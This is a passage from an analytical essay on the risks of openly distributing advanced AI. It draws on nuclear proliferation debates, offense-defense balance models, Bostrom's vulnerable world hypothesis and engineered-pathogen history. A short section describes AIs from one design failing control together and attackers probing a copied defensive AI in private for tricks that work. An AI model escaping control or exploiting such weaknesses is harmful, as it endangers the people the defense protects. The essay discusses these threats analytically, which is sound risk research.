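Finally, some of the victim's weapons must survive a first strike so that it can retaliate. It must not have to fire them at the first warning, which might be false, and they must not go off by accident or be used without authority. Waltz thought even poor countries could manage this, because warheads are small and easy to hide.

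### Would more owners be safer?

Waltz concluded that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons was "better than no spread and better than rapid spread". In *Why Iran Should Get the Bomb*, Waltz (2012) applied the idea to the Middle East, where he blamed much of the instability on Israel's nuclear monopoly and expected an Iranian bomb to restore the balance. His concern about a nuclear monopoly resembles Altman's fear of a single AI that nothing could counteract. If more nuclear powers make the world safer, perhaps more owners of advanced AI would too.

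Scott Sagan, another American political scientist, disagreed with Waltz about nuclear weapons for decades. In his chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a later book with the same title as Waltz's paper, he argues that the large organizations that handle the weapons do not behave like a single rational person. They follow routines and protect their own interests. Military officers may favour striking a rival before it finishes its own bomb, since they are trained to focus on winning a war and leave the politics afterwards to others. Sagan compared the Cold War to "walking across thin ice", and thought that other countries should not try it just because two had once made it across.

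Sagan and Waltz debated Iran at Columbia University in 2007. In *A nuclear Iran* (2007), Sagan said that those who manage nuclear weapons are "imperfect, normal human beings inside imperfect, normal organizations". One of his examples was Pakistan, whose scientist A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge and bomb designs abroad for personal profit, according to a reader's notes on the debate, *A Nuclear Iran* (2021). Waltz replied that fear of nuclear war had made even unstable governments careful. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) called the contest unfair because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once.

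Even if Waltz is right about governments, his argument does not extend to individuals, and he gave most of the reasons himself. One is the speed of spread. At Columbia he denied that nuclear weapons had proliferated at all, calling nine countries in more than fifty years "glacial spread". He thought slow spread gave governments time to learn caution, and he did not recommend rapid spread. A laboratory that publishes an AI makes it available to everyone at once.

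AI and nuclear weapons also differ in who would end up with them. Waltz reassured his readers that nuclear weapons would stay out of private hands. He did not expect Iran to pass a bomb to terrorists, because other countries could probably trace the material and because no government would hand something so costly to "parties that cannot be trusted or managed".

The difficulty of making a bomb also limits who owns one. Waltz observed that a nuclear program takes years of steady administration, so the least stable governments seldom start one, whereas anyone can download a program. A ruler also needs other people to carry out his orders. "One man alone does not make war," Waltz wrote. Considering whether deterrence would have restrained Hitler, he asked how many generals would have obeyed Hitler, and noted that no one responded when Hitler apparently ordered gas warfare in early 1945. A person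 with a sufficiently capable and obedient AI might not need anyone else.

The conditions for deterrence are also much harder to meet. Someone who releases a disease or a destructive program can hide among millions of possible suspects. Some attackers expect to die, so they have little to lose. The victims may still have all their weapons but no city to aim them at. Criminal law deters most people, but not everyone, and societies can tolerate its failures because an ordinary murderer kills few people.

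The number of owners matters as well as their character. Suppose each owner of a catastrophic weapon has a one in a thousand chance of using it in any year. The world could then expect one use about every 110 years with nine owners, but about a thousand uses a year with a million equally cautious owners. For the million to be as safe as the nine, each would have to be more than 100,000 times less likely to use the weapon. Having mostly good people among the owners makes little difference unless they can block the attacks.

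Deterrence does even less to prevent accidents. Alexander's householders still make mistakes, even though they die in their own explosions, which is as severe a penalty as any government could threaten.

### "Pretty okay"

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander wrote that things are "pretty okay" now that everyone from Israel to North Korea has nuclear weapons, and in the next sentence he contrasted this with giving the plans for "extremely unstable super-nukes" to every library in the country. The spread of nuclear weapons from one country to nine without disaster does little to show that open-sourced AI could spread safely too, because governments hold those weapons and building them requires uranium. If anything, the example favours a few competing laboratories that keep their AI to themselves.

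The absence of nuclear war since Hiroshima and Nagasaki is also weaker evidence than it sounds. About seventy years had passed when Alexander wrote. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% in each of those years, the chance of avoiding one throughout would still have been about 50%. With a 2% risk, it would have been about 24%. The record makes a very high annual risk unlikely, but it is consistent with a 1% annual risk, which would make a nuclear war within three centuries about 95% likely. Waltz's statement in 2007 that deterrence had worked "100 percent of the time" has the same limitation.

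### A bomb only destroys

The best reply to the nuclear comparison is that a nuclear weapon is good for very little except destruction, so a household loses nothing it would want by not having one. Without advanced AI, the same household might miss out on a good doctor, a patient teacher and a cheap lawyer. The case for withholding AI would therefore be weaker even if AI were as dangerous as the bomb.

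How much AI's benefits weaken the nuclear weapons objection depends on what the danger is. If open AI led to occasional attacks that each killed a few hundred people, its benefits might well outweigh the harm, as most people think the benefits of cars outweigh road deaths. If it carried a serious risk of extinction, getting the benefits some years earlier would hardly compensate. It also matters whether people can have the benefits without the AI itself, as when a patient takes a drug that an AI designed.

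AI's usefulness in defense is a more direct problem for the objection. Waltz thought small nuclear weapons might help an army hold a border, but May's question about good people with bombs worked because a household's bomb cannot stop its neighbour's. AI might find a software flaw before an attacker exploits it, or help design a vaccine against a disease used in an attack. These defenses may be enough against some kinds of attack but not others.

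### How governments shared nuclear technology

Nuclear technology has peaceful uses too, above all electricity, and governments had to decide how to share them. In 1946, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard et al.) proposed a compromise that divided atomic activities into "safe" and "dangerous" ones. An international agency would carry out the dangerous activities itself and license the safe ones to governments and private users. The report's consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, rejected a complete international monopoly because it would disrupt so much of industry that countries might never agree to it. Acheson's committee also saw little hope in letting countries run their own programs under a promise of restraint, with an international police force only to inspect them.

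The plan gave up secrecy in stages. The agency would first take over raw materials, then industrial production, and finally explosives, and would need to know how to build a bomb only at the last stage. The consultants accepted that this would speed up the end of the American monopoly, which they thought would end anyway, but they were much less willing to give up control of the material. Spying soon gave some support to their view that the monopoly would end. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb program, that the key ideas behind advanced AI would probably leak even from a laboratory with equally strict security.

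A version of the plan, the Baruch Plan, went to the United Nations in 1946 and failed. According to one work in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. In 1953 President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, which offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, extended a similar bargain to all its members without nuclear weapons. They promise not to acquire any and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and in return they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy. The same work argues that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

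The bargain has been imperfect, because civilian technology can bring a country close to a weapon. Waltz cited experts who believed that Japan could build one at short notice. But governments shared only the benefits and some of the technology, with safeguards on the material that could become a weapon. None proposed to make the world safer by giving bombs to all its citizens. Their approach is closer to OpenAI's later language about distributing the benefits of AI than to the plan Altman described to Levy.

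The bargain would be harder to apply to AI. Inspectors can measure uranium and look for enrichment plants, but they cannot count the copies of a file. Safe and dangerous activities are also harder to separate, since an AI may need much the same knowledge of biology to design a vaccine as to design a disease.

### Nuclear analogies since 2015

Some of OpenAI's founders later made nuclear comparisons. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an international body for superintelligence modelled on the IAEA, as Hatz notes. Altman has also suggested an AI version of the American agency that regulates nuclear power plants, and Musk has called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Chakravorti (2026) argued in Foreign Policy that people should compare AI with nuclear weapons instead of reflexively comparing it with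 electrification or the Industrial Revolution.

Scholars who reject the analogy usually point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, software is hard to detect, and governments disagree about the danger. Hatz thinks these critics miss much of the analogy's purpose. In the works she reviewed, researchers often use nuclear history to borrow concepts, learn which policies failed, or get ambitious proposals considered, none of which requires AI to be much like a bomb. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a 2026 position paper, defends the comparison on similarly practical grounds. It grants that no historical analogy is perfect but argues that the stakes are comparable and that AI researchers already share intuitions about deterrence.

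Most of this work is about governments. One proposal that Hatz describes, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, adapts deterrence to superintelligence. A country that tried to dominate the world with AI would risk attacks on its AI infrastructure. Under another proposal, Chips for Peace, countries would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits, and together restrict the supply of chips to countries that do not take part. Either might work between a few governments with large, visible data centers, but neither includes a way to deter a million people who already have the AI on their own machines.

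AI Frontiers rejects nuclear-style controls partly because AI has no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium. The lack of one is a serious problem for anyone designing an IAEA for AI. But the bomb Alexander imagined was frightening because it had no scarce ingredient either. If AI Frontiers is right, the same fact that makes AI less like a real nuclear weapon than many policymakers assume also makes it more like Alexander's bomb.

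### What the objection can do without

Much of the nuclear imagery is incidental to the objection, including the explosion, the arms race between governments, and a technology whose main purpose is war. The objection also does not depend on Musk's claim that AI is potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. A technology more dangerous than a bomb could still be safer when widely available, if those who had it could use it to protect people.

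The misuse version needs all four features in the table, while the accident version needs only the first three. The easiest features to defend are cheap access, at least for software that anyone can copy, and the failure of deterrence, at least for attackers who can hide or do not mind dying. Whether one person could cause a catastrophe depends on how capable the AI is and what else the attack requires.

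The comparison is least useful for judging whether people could defend against advanced AI, which Altman and his critics disagreed about. Anyone who hears "nuclear weapon" already assumes that there is no defense, so the analogy presupposes that there is none against AI either.

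## The unstated premise that defense keeps pace with offense

The nuclear comparison presupposes that there is no defense, but OpenAI's argument for distributing AI depends on the assumption that well-meaning people with AI could block what a malicious person with equally good AI tried to do. Altman came closest to defending this assumption in his comparison with human society.

Societies stop most criminals only after they have committed a crime. A burglar may break into a dozen houses before the police catch him, and the town can replace what he stole. That does not work when the first crime does irreparable harm. Suppose one of a town's 10,000 residents wants to poison the reservoir. The other 9,999 are safe only if they can guard the water, detect the poison before anyone drinks it, or treat everybody who does. If they can do none of these, outnumbering the poisoner does not protect them.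 Giving every resident the same excellent chemistry laboratory helps the poisoner make a poison and helps his neighbours make a test for it, but the neighbours are better off only if the test works in time.

Neither Altman nor Musk said that defense would keep pace with offense. The premise is inferred from what their argument needs, and they may have had other grounds for confidence. Perhaps they expected people to catch most plotters before an attack, or thought a monopoly so dangerous that preventing it would be worth a few successful attacks. But catching plotters is itself a defense, and it would have to work nearly every time against the worst attacks. If they accepted a few successful attacks, they would have to give up the claim that many AIs would stop the bad actors.

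### Bostrom's cheap organism

Bostrom wrote in his 2016 paper on openness that offense might have an advantage over defense at some level of technology, perhaps even at the highest level. His example was a mature biotechnology that lets people cheaply engineer a microorganism that can wreck the natural environment, while guarding against its release and spread remains prohibitively expensive. If many independent groups have the technology, one of them will probably release the organism eventually, and the risk grows with the number of groups. The release might happen by accident, in a war, during an attempt at blackmail, or because somebody wants the world to end.

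He then asked whether the same might be true of cyberwarfare, advanced drones, molecular nanotechnology (building things with atomic precision), or some weapon nobody has thought of that superintelligent AIs would invent. He did not claim that offense has the advantage in any of them. He argued that a world unable to coordinate is gambling that no technology will ever come along for which "nature too strongly favors destruction over creation".

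This passage comes from Bostrom's discussion of a singleton, a world with one coordinated decision-making body at the highest level, and was not a reply to OpenAI. The term covers a government that reflects many people's wishes as well as one that serves a few. Bostrom argued that openness makes a singleton less likely, and that without one nobody could reliably prevent the organism's release. Earlier in the paper he quoted Musk's remark about the best defense against misuse, but only to explain why openness might prevent a monopoly. He did not contrast the two passages, but the same fact supports both. When nobody has an AI superpower, there is no monopoly, but there is also nobody who can stop everyone else from releasing the organism.

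### Measuring offense against defense

The offense-defense balance is how much a defender must spend to offset what an attacker spends. In a 1978 article about countries that want only to be safe but end up threatening each other, the political scientist Robert Jervis asked whether a country had to spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar an opponent spent on offensive forces. He also asked whether it was better to strike first or to wait, given the forces both sides already had. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) calls his article foundational but follows later scholars in treating the advantage of striking first as a separate subject.

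That advantage has little to do with the misuse of AI. Two armies facing each other may each gain by moving first, but someone who releases Bostrom's organism is not trying to act before an opponent does. Deterrence is also a separate matter, because a threat to retaliate does not make an attack easier to block.

Scholars often express the balance as a ratio. Garfinkel and Dafoe quote an example in which a country must invest $3 million to defeat a defender who has invested $1 million, which makes the balance 3:1. Such a ratio suits countries of similar size, but a majority facing a few criminals can tolerate a terrible ratio because it is so much richer than they are. A burglar's crowbar costs perhaps $20, while fitting a $200 lock to each of 100 million homes costs $20 billion, a billion times as much, and people pay it without much complaint.

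A harm is offense-dominant if it stays much cheaper to cause than to prevent even when attackers and defenders have equally good tools. Burglary is offense-dominant by that standard, and societies survive it. The majority's wealth is a good reason for some of Altman's optimism, but that reason no longer holds when protecting each target is expensive and there are many of them. Spending $10 million on each of a million possible targets would cost $10 trillion.

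The balance is also easy to misjudge. Historians often say that the First World War's long, grinding battles surprised European governments because they had not seen how far machine guns and barbed wire favoured the defender. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, asks whether there is any meaningful balance that affects how likely and how severe wars are. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that there is no single balance. The balance depends on the kind of attack, its aim and the opponents, so there is no general answer to whether AI favours offense.

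A larger offensive advantage is also not always worse for the countries involved. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage. They do worst when offense has a moderate one, because they must then arm heavily to keep the peace, and any war that comes is large. When offense has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and cheaper. A country can survive losing a short war, but this offers little reassurance about Bostrom's organism, which spreads by itself and which nobody can stop early.

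### A million people who could attack

How good a defense has to be depends on how many people could attack. Suppose that *n* people hold some catastrophic capability and each has a chance *q* of trying to use it in any year. By the same formula as for Bostrom's reckless teams, the chance of at least one attempt is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

With a million holders and a one-in-a-million chance each, the risk is about 63% a year, compared with 0.0005% for five holders. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured *q*. Bostrom drew the same contrast without the arithmetic in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He wrote that if only one in a million of those able to start a nuclear war would choose to, it would not be so alarming for a handful of people to have the ability.

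Suppose that defenders stop a fraction *s* of all attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*(1 − *s*))^*n*. To reduce this chance to 1% a year with a million holders, defenders must stop about 99% of attempts.

| Holders, each with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of trying | Chance of at least one attempt in a year | Share of attempts that defenders must stop to keep the yearly risk at 1% |
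|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0005% | None |
| 1 million | 63% | 99% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 99.9% |
| 1 billion | Practically certain | 99.999% |

Even a 1% annual risk adds up to about 40% over fifty years. Defenders would have to stop 99.9995% of attempts to make a million holders as safe as five holders with no defense.

These calculations assume that one person's attempt does not make another's more or less likely, and that each attempt's chance of getting past the defense is independent of the others. Neither assumption is quite realistic. Attackers copy each other, and Bostrom expected that once somebody had destroyed a city, the idea would be in everyone's mind.

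Copying has little effect on the yearly risk of a successful attempt if it only bunches the attempts together. Suppose they come in bursts of ten but still average one a year. A burst then happens about once a decade, and the chance of any attempt in a given year falls from 63% to about 10%. But a defense that stops 99% of attempts will let at least one through in roughly a tenth of the bursts, so the yearly risk of a success stays at about 1%.

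A weakness matters much more when every attacker can exploit it. Suppose defenders reliably block 99 of 100 methods of attack but can't block the last. If attackers choose methods at random, 1% of them succeed. Once somebody posts the unblocked method online, all of them can succeed until the defenders close the gap. People who use the same AI are also quite likely to find the same gap.

The arithmetic applies to well-meaning people too. If a thousand scientists each decide whether publishing a dangerous discovery would do more good than harm, the one who most overestimates the good may publish it and so decide for all of them. Bostrom and his colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse.

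### Losses that people can absorb

Defenders do not need to stop nearly every attack when the losses are small and recoverable. Suppose criminals attempt 10,000 frauds a year against a bank with a million customers, each successful fraud takes $5,000, and the bank stops 99% of them. The remaining 100 cost $500,000, or 50 cents a customer. The bank refunds the victims and studies how the thieves got in. If it stopped only 90%, the cost would be $5 a customer, which is worse but not disastrous.

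Altman's comparison with human society fits fraud well. The losses add up, but the honest majority can share them, and banks can learn from each failure how to prevent the next. But if each successful attack killed millions of people, a defense that stopped 99% of 10,000 attempts a year would still allow a catastrophe about every four days.

Between these extremes, the harm from one success and the difficulty of achieving it both matter. In his 2019 paper, Bostrom compared two tasks that would each take five semi-skilled people a year and differ only in the harm one success would do. If the result were a bulky nuclear bomb of a few kilotons, he thought most cities would probably survive, though an organization like al-Qaeda would become much more dangerous. If the result were a biological agent that could kill billions of people after a single release, he expected civilization to be destroyed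 within a few years.

### When attackers and defenders both invest more

Better AI might raise the share of attacks that defenders can stop. Giving it to everyone is a bit like increasing what both sides invest, and Garfinkel and Dafoe studied what happens to the balance when both investments grow together. In their simplest example, a country that walls off half its border gets little protection, because an invader can go through the gap. Twice the spending would finish the wall and give far more than twice the protection. Before the Second World War, France built a line of forts along part of its eastern border but did not extend it along the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost. Germany's successful invasion plan depended on that gap.

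They built a similar model of zero-days, which are software flaws that the makers and users of a program do not know about. Suppose a system has *N* such flaws. Attackers find *A* of them at random and defenders find and repair *D* of them at random. Attackers can use only the flaws that they have found and the defenders have missed. As long as neither side has found everything, the number they can expect to use is

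*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*.

If a system has ten flaws and attackers and defenders each find one, attackers can expect 0.9 usable flaws, because the defenders have probably found a different one. If each side finds five, attackers can expect 2.5. The number falls to 1.6 if each side finds eight, and to zero if each finds all ten. Extra effort on both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions.

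The majority does better still if it searches harder than its attackers. If defenders always find twice as many of the ten flaws as attackers do, the expected number of flaws attackers can use never exceeds 1.25, and it falls to zero once attackers have found five and defenders all ten. Altman's good majority could plausibly win this way, by finding the holes first and closing them all.

The mechanism works only if defenders can defeat an attack at any point they fully protect and have the resources to protect every point. Software meets the first requirement because hackers cannot exploit a repaired flaw, but the privately owned nuclear bombs in May's question do not meet it.

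Missile defense fails the second requirement. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, and a ship cannot fire too many at once because they would get in each other's way. Suppose each side fires the same number and each interceptor has an even chance of hitting its target. If the attacker fires ten missiles, five get past, and if it fires a thousand, 500 do, so more investment on both sides only helps the attacker.

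The zero-day model is also simplified in ways that favour defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that no new flaws appear during the search, but programmers add flaws whenever they write new code, and defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers add them. The computer security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers are unlikely to rediscover any particular flaw that defenders find. If so, defensive searching accomplishes little, and more effort on both sides strongly favours offense. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the most sophisticated study of rediscovery supports him, though not conclusively.

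Rescorla's view is compatible with the model if flaws are plentiful. If a system had 10,000 flaws and attackers and defenders each found 100, the attackers would still have about 99 they could use. If search tools improve enough to find most of the 10,000, the advantage shifts to the defenders. This happens sooner if both sides tend to find the same flaws, as they might when they use the same AI.

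Even where Garfinkel and Dafoe are right that defenders gain in the long run, people must first get through a period in which attackers gain. For fraud or ordinary hacking, that means some years of high financial losses. When one successful attack could kill millions, many people might not live to benefit from better defenses. Garfinkel and Dafoe did not model attacks with pathogens and suggested them as a topic for later work. AI might also change the balance by creating new kinds of attack, as the invention of computers did, which would give defenders new weak points to protect.

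### Easy nukes

In a 2019 paper, Bostrom considered a technology for which adequate defenses arrive too late or never. He imagined that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Unlike Alexander's bomb made from car parts, this one works as intended, and Bostrom expected nihilists, extortionists, people seeking revenge and people who just wanted to see what would happen to destroy many cities with it. Hundreds of people acting separately would each destroy a city, and together they would destroy civilization.

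He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless governments become far better at preventing crimes and cooperating with one another. He defined devastation as anything at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or halving world economic output for more than ten years. He claimed only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis was false.

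A period of vulnerability ends when people can stop the attacks at a reasonable cost, so Bostrom worries about technologies for which that takes too long or never happens. He also doubted that reducing the number of people who want to destroy civilization, whom he called the "apocalyptic residual", would help much. Nobody knows whether a future black ball would need one such person or many thousands. If every power of ten in that range is about equally likely, halving their number helps only in the few cases where the whole group would have been large enough but half of it would not be. He guessed that halving it would reduce the risk by 5% or 10%. This weakens the first step of the distribution argument. Most people may well be good, but Bostrom found it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, and one in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide.

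The economist Robin Hanson objected in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He noted that many people in the technology world believed small groups were becoming able to do more damage with guns, bombs, poisons, germs, planes and hacking, but said he had never seen a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He also worried that planning around very unlikely but extreme cases leads to bad policy, as it does in law.

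Hanson's first point counts against anyone who claims that the danger is already growing. It is weaker against Bostrom, as Hanson partly acknowledged, because Bostrom did not say that the world was vulnerable. A single invention could also change what individuals can do without any earlier trend to give warning. But a danger that shows no signs before it arrives is almost impossible to check for, and a story about glass and batteries is not evidence that any real technology resembles it. The premise about offense and defense therefore has to be tested on particular technologies.

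Other critics have concentrated on Bostrom's remedies. His most extreme example was a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings, and officers intervene when it flags something suspicious. He calculated that monitoring everyone in the world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of global output, but left open whether it would be desirable overall. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against it. In the comments, its author wrote that such surveillance would probably do more harm than good, and that vaccines, protective equipment and drugs can reduce the danger from an engineered disease without it. If those defenses are good enough, the disease is not a black ball, so the argument about surveillance becomes an argument about how well defenses work.

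Bostrom's story is also a problem for those who want to keep dangerous AI secret. To persuade other physicists not to publish, Szilard has to tell them why, which spreads the secret. If the government closes the physics departments, the expelled students will wonder why until some of them work it out. Bostrom thought the secret would get out eventually, and probably soon. If the same is true of advanced AI, critics of OpenAI can hope to delay its spread but not to prevent it, and the value of a delay depends on whether anyone uses it to build defenses.

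### When the defenders' AIs fail

All of this assumes that the defenders' AIs do what the defenders want. Bostrom warned that AIs built from the same template may share a flaw, which would make them more likely to fail together. Suppose ten AIs each have a 10% chance of a serious control failure. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they were designed separately and fail independently, but it may be as high as 10% if they are copies of one design.

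Using identical AIs makes it less likely that any will fail. If each design has a 10% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 65% with ten independent designs and only 10% with ten copies of the same design. But Altman's plan relied on sound AIs to restrain the others, and if one copy fails, they all do. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that openness had an ambiguous effect on diversity, since it would also bring in more developers.

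He saw other ways for a group of AIs to fail. AIs that each work properly alone might still cause a disaster together, as simple trading programs did in the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. AIs that could plan and coordinate with one another might cause one in more complicated ways. A balance among them might also hold for years and then collapse when one made a technological breakthrough.

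Bostrom described conditions under which Altman's idea could work. Different developers would give their AIs different goals, no AI would be strong enough to seize control alone or in a coalition, and the AIs would compete to offer people good terms, as companies compete for customers. He thought this would probably require a state powerful enough to enforce the law on the AIs. He suggested that without one, people might live like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which sought safety by siding with whichever great power seemed likely to win. He added that if having many AIs did make the world safer, a single developer might be better placed to build them all, because it could keep them equally strong.

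A shared design also creates a risk of misuse, even if no AI escapes control. An attacker who has a copy of the AI that protects a hospital can try thousands of tricks on it in private and use only the one that works. Defenders can search their own copies for the same weaknesses, and when one defender finds a fix, everyone can install it. Who gains more depends largely on whether attackers can exploit a weakness before most defenders have fixed it.

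### A test with equal AI

To test whether defense keeps pace, suppose that attackers and defenders have equally good AI and that the defenders' AIs obey them. These are the conditions the distribution argument requires. If attackers still have the advantage, it does not come from better AI, so giving defenders the same AI will not remove it.

A comparison of defense and attack should count everything that defenders must protect and whatever the attacker needs besides AI, such as equipment, materials and practical skill. After a defense is designed, someone still has to build it and get it to the people at risk. An AI might design a good lock in a second, but people would still have to make and install 100 million of them.

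Whether a repair is fast enough depends on the speed of the attack. A repair that takes a week is quick if the harm builds up over a year, but too late if the harm is complete in a day. Repair includes both closing the gap the attacker used and restoring what the victims lost. A bank can fix its security and refund its customers, but restoration is impossible for victims who have died.

The more damage one successful attack can do, the more reliable the defense must be. The majority can withstand many successful attacks if each does little damage, even if attacks take far fewer resources to carry out than to prevent. But a defense that usually works may not be enough when one success would do enormous damage.

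| | Bank fraud | Easy nukes |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of attack and protection | Attempts are cheap, and banks can afford to stop most of them | Bombs are cheap, and no affordable protection may exist |
| Speed of repair | Days, before most customers suffer any harm | Years to rebuild, and nothing restores the dead |
| Damage from one success | A loss that the bank can refund | A city |

The same technology can produce different results at different times. A vaccine that takes a year to produce may be too slow against an epidemic that peaks in three months, while one that takes six weeks might stop most of it. Whether defenders with AI equal to the attackers' could keep pace therefore depends on how much it would speed up each part of the defense, including the parts that rely on factories, laboratories and people.

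## Engineered pathogens: would attackers keep the advantage?

Bostrom's cheap organism is frightening because a contagious disease spreads with no further help from whoever released it. In biology, though, neither side can get far with AI alone. Attackers need laboratory skill and equipment, and defenders need factories, clinics and public cooperation. If both sides had equally good AI, the advantage would go to whichever side was delayed less by physical work.

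### A disease that makes its own copies

Once a contagious pathogen is spreading, it can infect more people without further work by the attacker, but defenders have to protect each person individually. A country of 300 million people needs 300 million courses of vaccine, staff to give them, and people willing to take them. Most computers can install a software fix overnight, but there is no comparably fast way to update people's immune systems.

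Speed is the main reason to think attackers have the advantage. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, defenses against an engineered pathogen would lag because they are complex and slow to develop, while the pathogen keeps multiplying. Many natural viruses still have no cure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that offense is currently ahead in biosecurity and that AI may increase its lead. One study is weak evidence for a general conclusion, but the experience of COVID-19 also supports it.

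Chinese scientists released the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. Moderna and US government scientists had settled on a vaccine design by 13 January. American regulators authorized the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the genome came out. Testing and manufacturing took up nearly all of that time, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic had caused about 15 million excess deaths by the end of 2021.

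The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, has since set a target of 100 days for developing a vaccine. Even that may be too long. If ten people are infected initially and the total doubles every five days, about 41,000 will have caught the disease after 60 days and about 10 million after 100. AI might help plan trials and run factories, but researchers still have to vaccinate volunteers and wait to see whether they fall ill.

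### The dispute over influenza research

When OpenAI announced its plan, biologists had been arguing for four years about whether to create and publish dangerous knowledge for defense. In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Biologists call such work gain-of-function research because it gives an organism a new ability.

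In December 2011 a US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details, for fear that somebody would repeat the work to do harm. Three months later, after seeing revised papers, the board voted for publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The journals published both.

Supporters said the results would help health agencies recognize dangerous strains in birds and prepare vaccines early. Critics doubted that the agencies could make much use of the results, and feared that a virus would escape. In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the United States paused funding for this kind of work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause lasted until December 2017.

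Expert estimates of the risk differed by a factor of at least three million. Two critics, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, estimated in 2014 that a year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier's calculation for his laboratory implied one pandemic about every 33 billion years.

Bostrom cited a published 2015 debate that included Fouchier and Lipsitch, but only as a parallel to his point that outsiders may judge an AI's safety better than its developers do.

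The dispute also bears on the balance between offense and defense, because the same finding could help a vaccine designer or an attacker. A defender who learns which changes make a virus dangerous still has to monitor poultry around the world and get vaccines made, while an attacker needs to make only one virus. The history of bioterrorism suggests, however, that making one is hard.

### Few attacks, mostly failures

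In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote the story of the bomb made from car parts, observed that the median death toll of the non-state attacks in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents is zero. In 1984, followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh gave 751 people in Oregon food poisoning to keep voters away from a local election, and nobody died. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and plenty of money, tried repeatedly in the early 1990s to kill people with biological agents and is not known to have succeeded. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed more than a dozen people, used nerve gas. Mailed anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory.

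Aum's failures suggest that money and textbooks do not make up for a lack of practical skill. Its choice of agent also limited the harm. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, and Alexander wrote that most of the classic agents "don't scale".

Most attackers also want something that an uncontrolled epidemic would ruin. Separatists hope to govern their own people, and a government that released a contagious disease might soon lose its own soldiers to it. This is less reassuring about the people Bostrom called the apocalyptic residual. Aum's leader preached that the end of the world was near, so his cult was held back by a lack of ability rather than a lack of motive.

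The median is a very poor guide to the worst case. If 999 attacks killed nobody and one killed 10 million people, the median would be zero and the average 10,000. Most natural outbreaks also stay small, but the 1918 influenza killed tens of millions. A short record can't rule out such extremes either. If each attempt had a 1 in 20 chance of being catastrophic, there would still be about an 8% chance of no catastrophe in 50 attempts. The attackers in the older cases also had no AI to help them.

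Alexander accepted that mass killing by disease is possible. He expected AI to make attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would alarm governments in time. But he conceded that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attempt in between. Going from twofold to a thousandfold takes about nine doublings, or three years if effectiveness doubles every four months. If somebody attempted an attack every two years on average, there would be about a 22% chance of no attempt in that time.

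Contagion weakens his argument further. A disease's reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of people each infected person infects. When *R* is below 1, an outbreak dies out after about 1/(1 − *R*) infections for each person infected at the start, which is two if *R* is 0.5 and ten if *R* is 0.9. When *R* is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until people change their behaviour or most of them have had the disease. A small rise in *R*, from 0.9 to 1.1, can therefore turn a local outbreak into a possible pandemic, and a medium-sized disaster may not come first as a warning.

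### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

If practical skill is the main barrier, AI could increase the danger by teaching it. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities.

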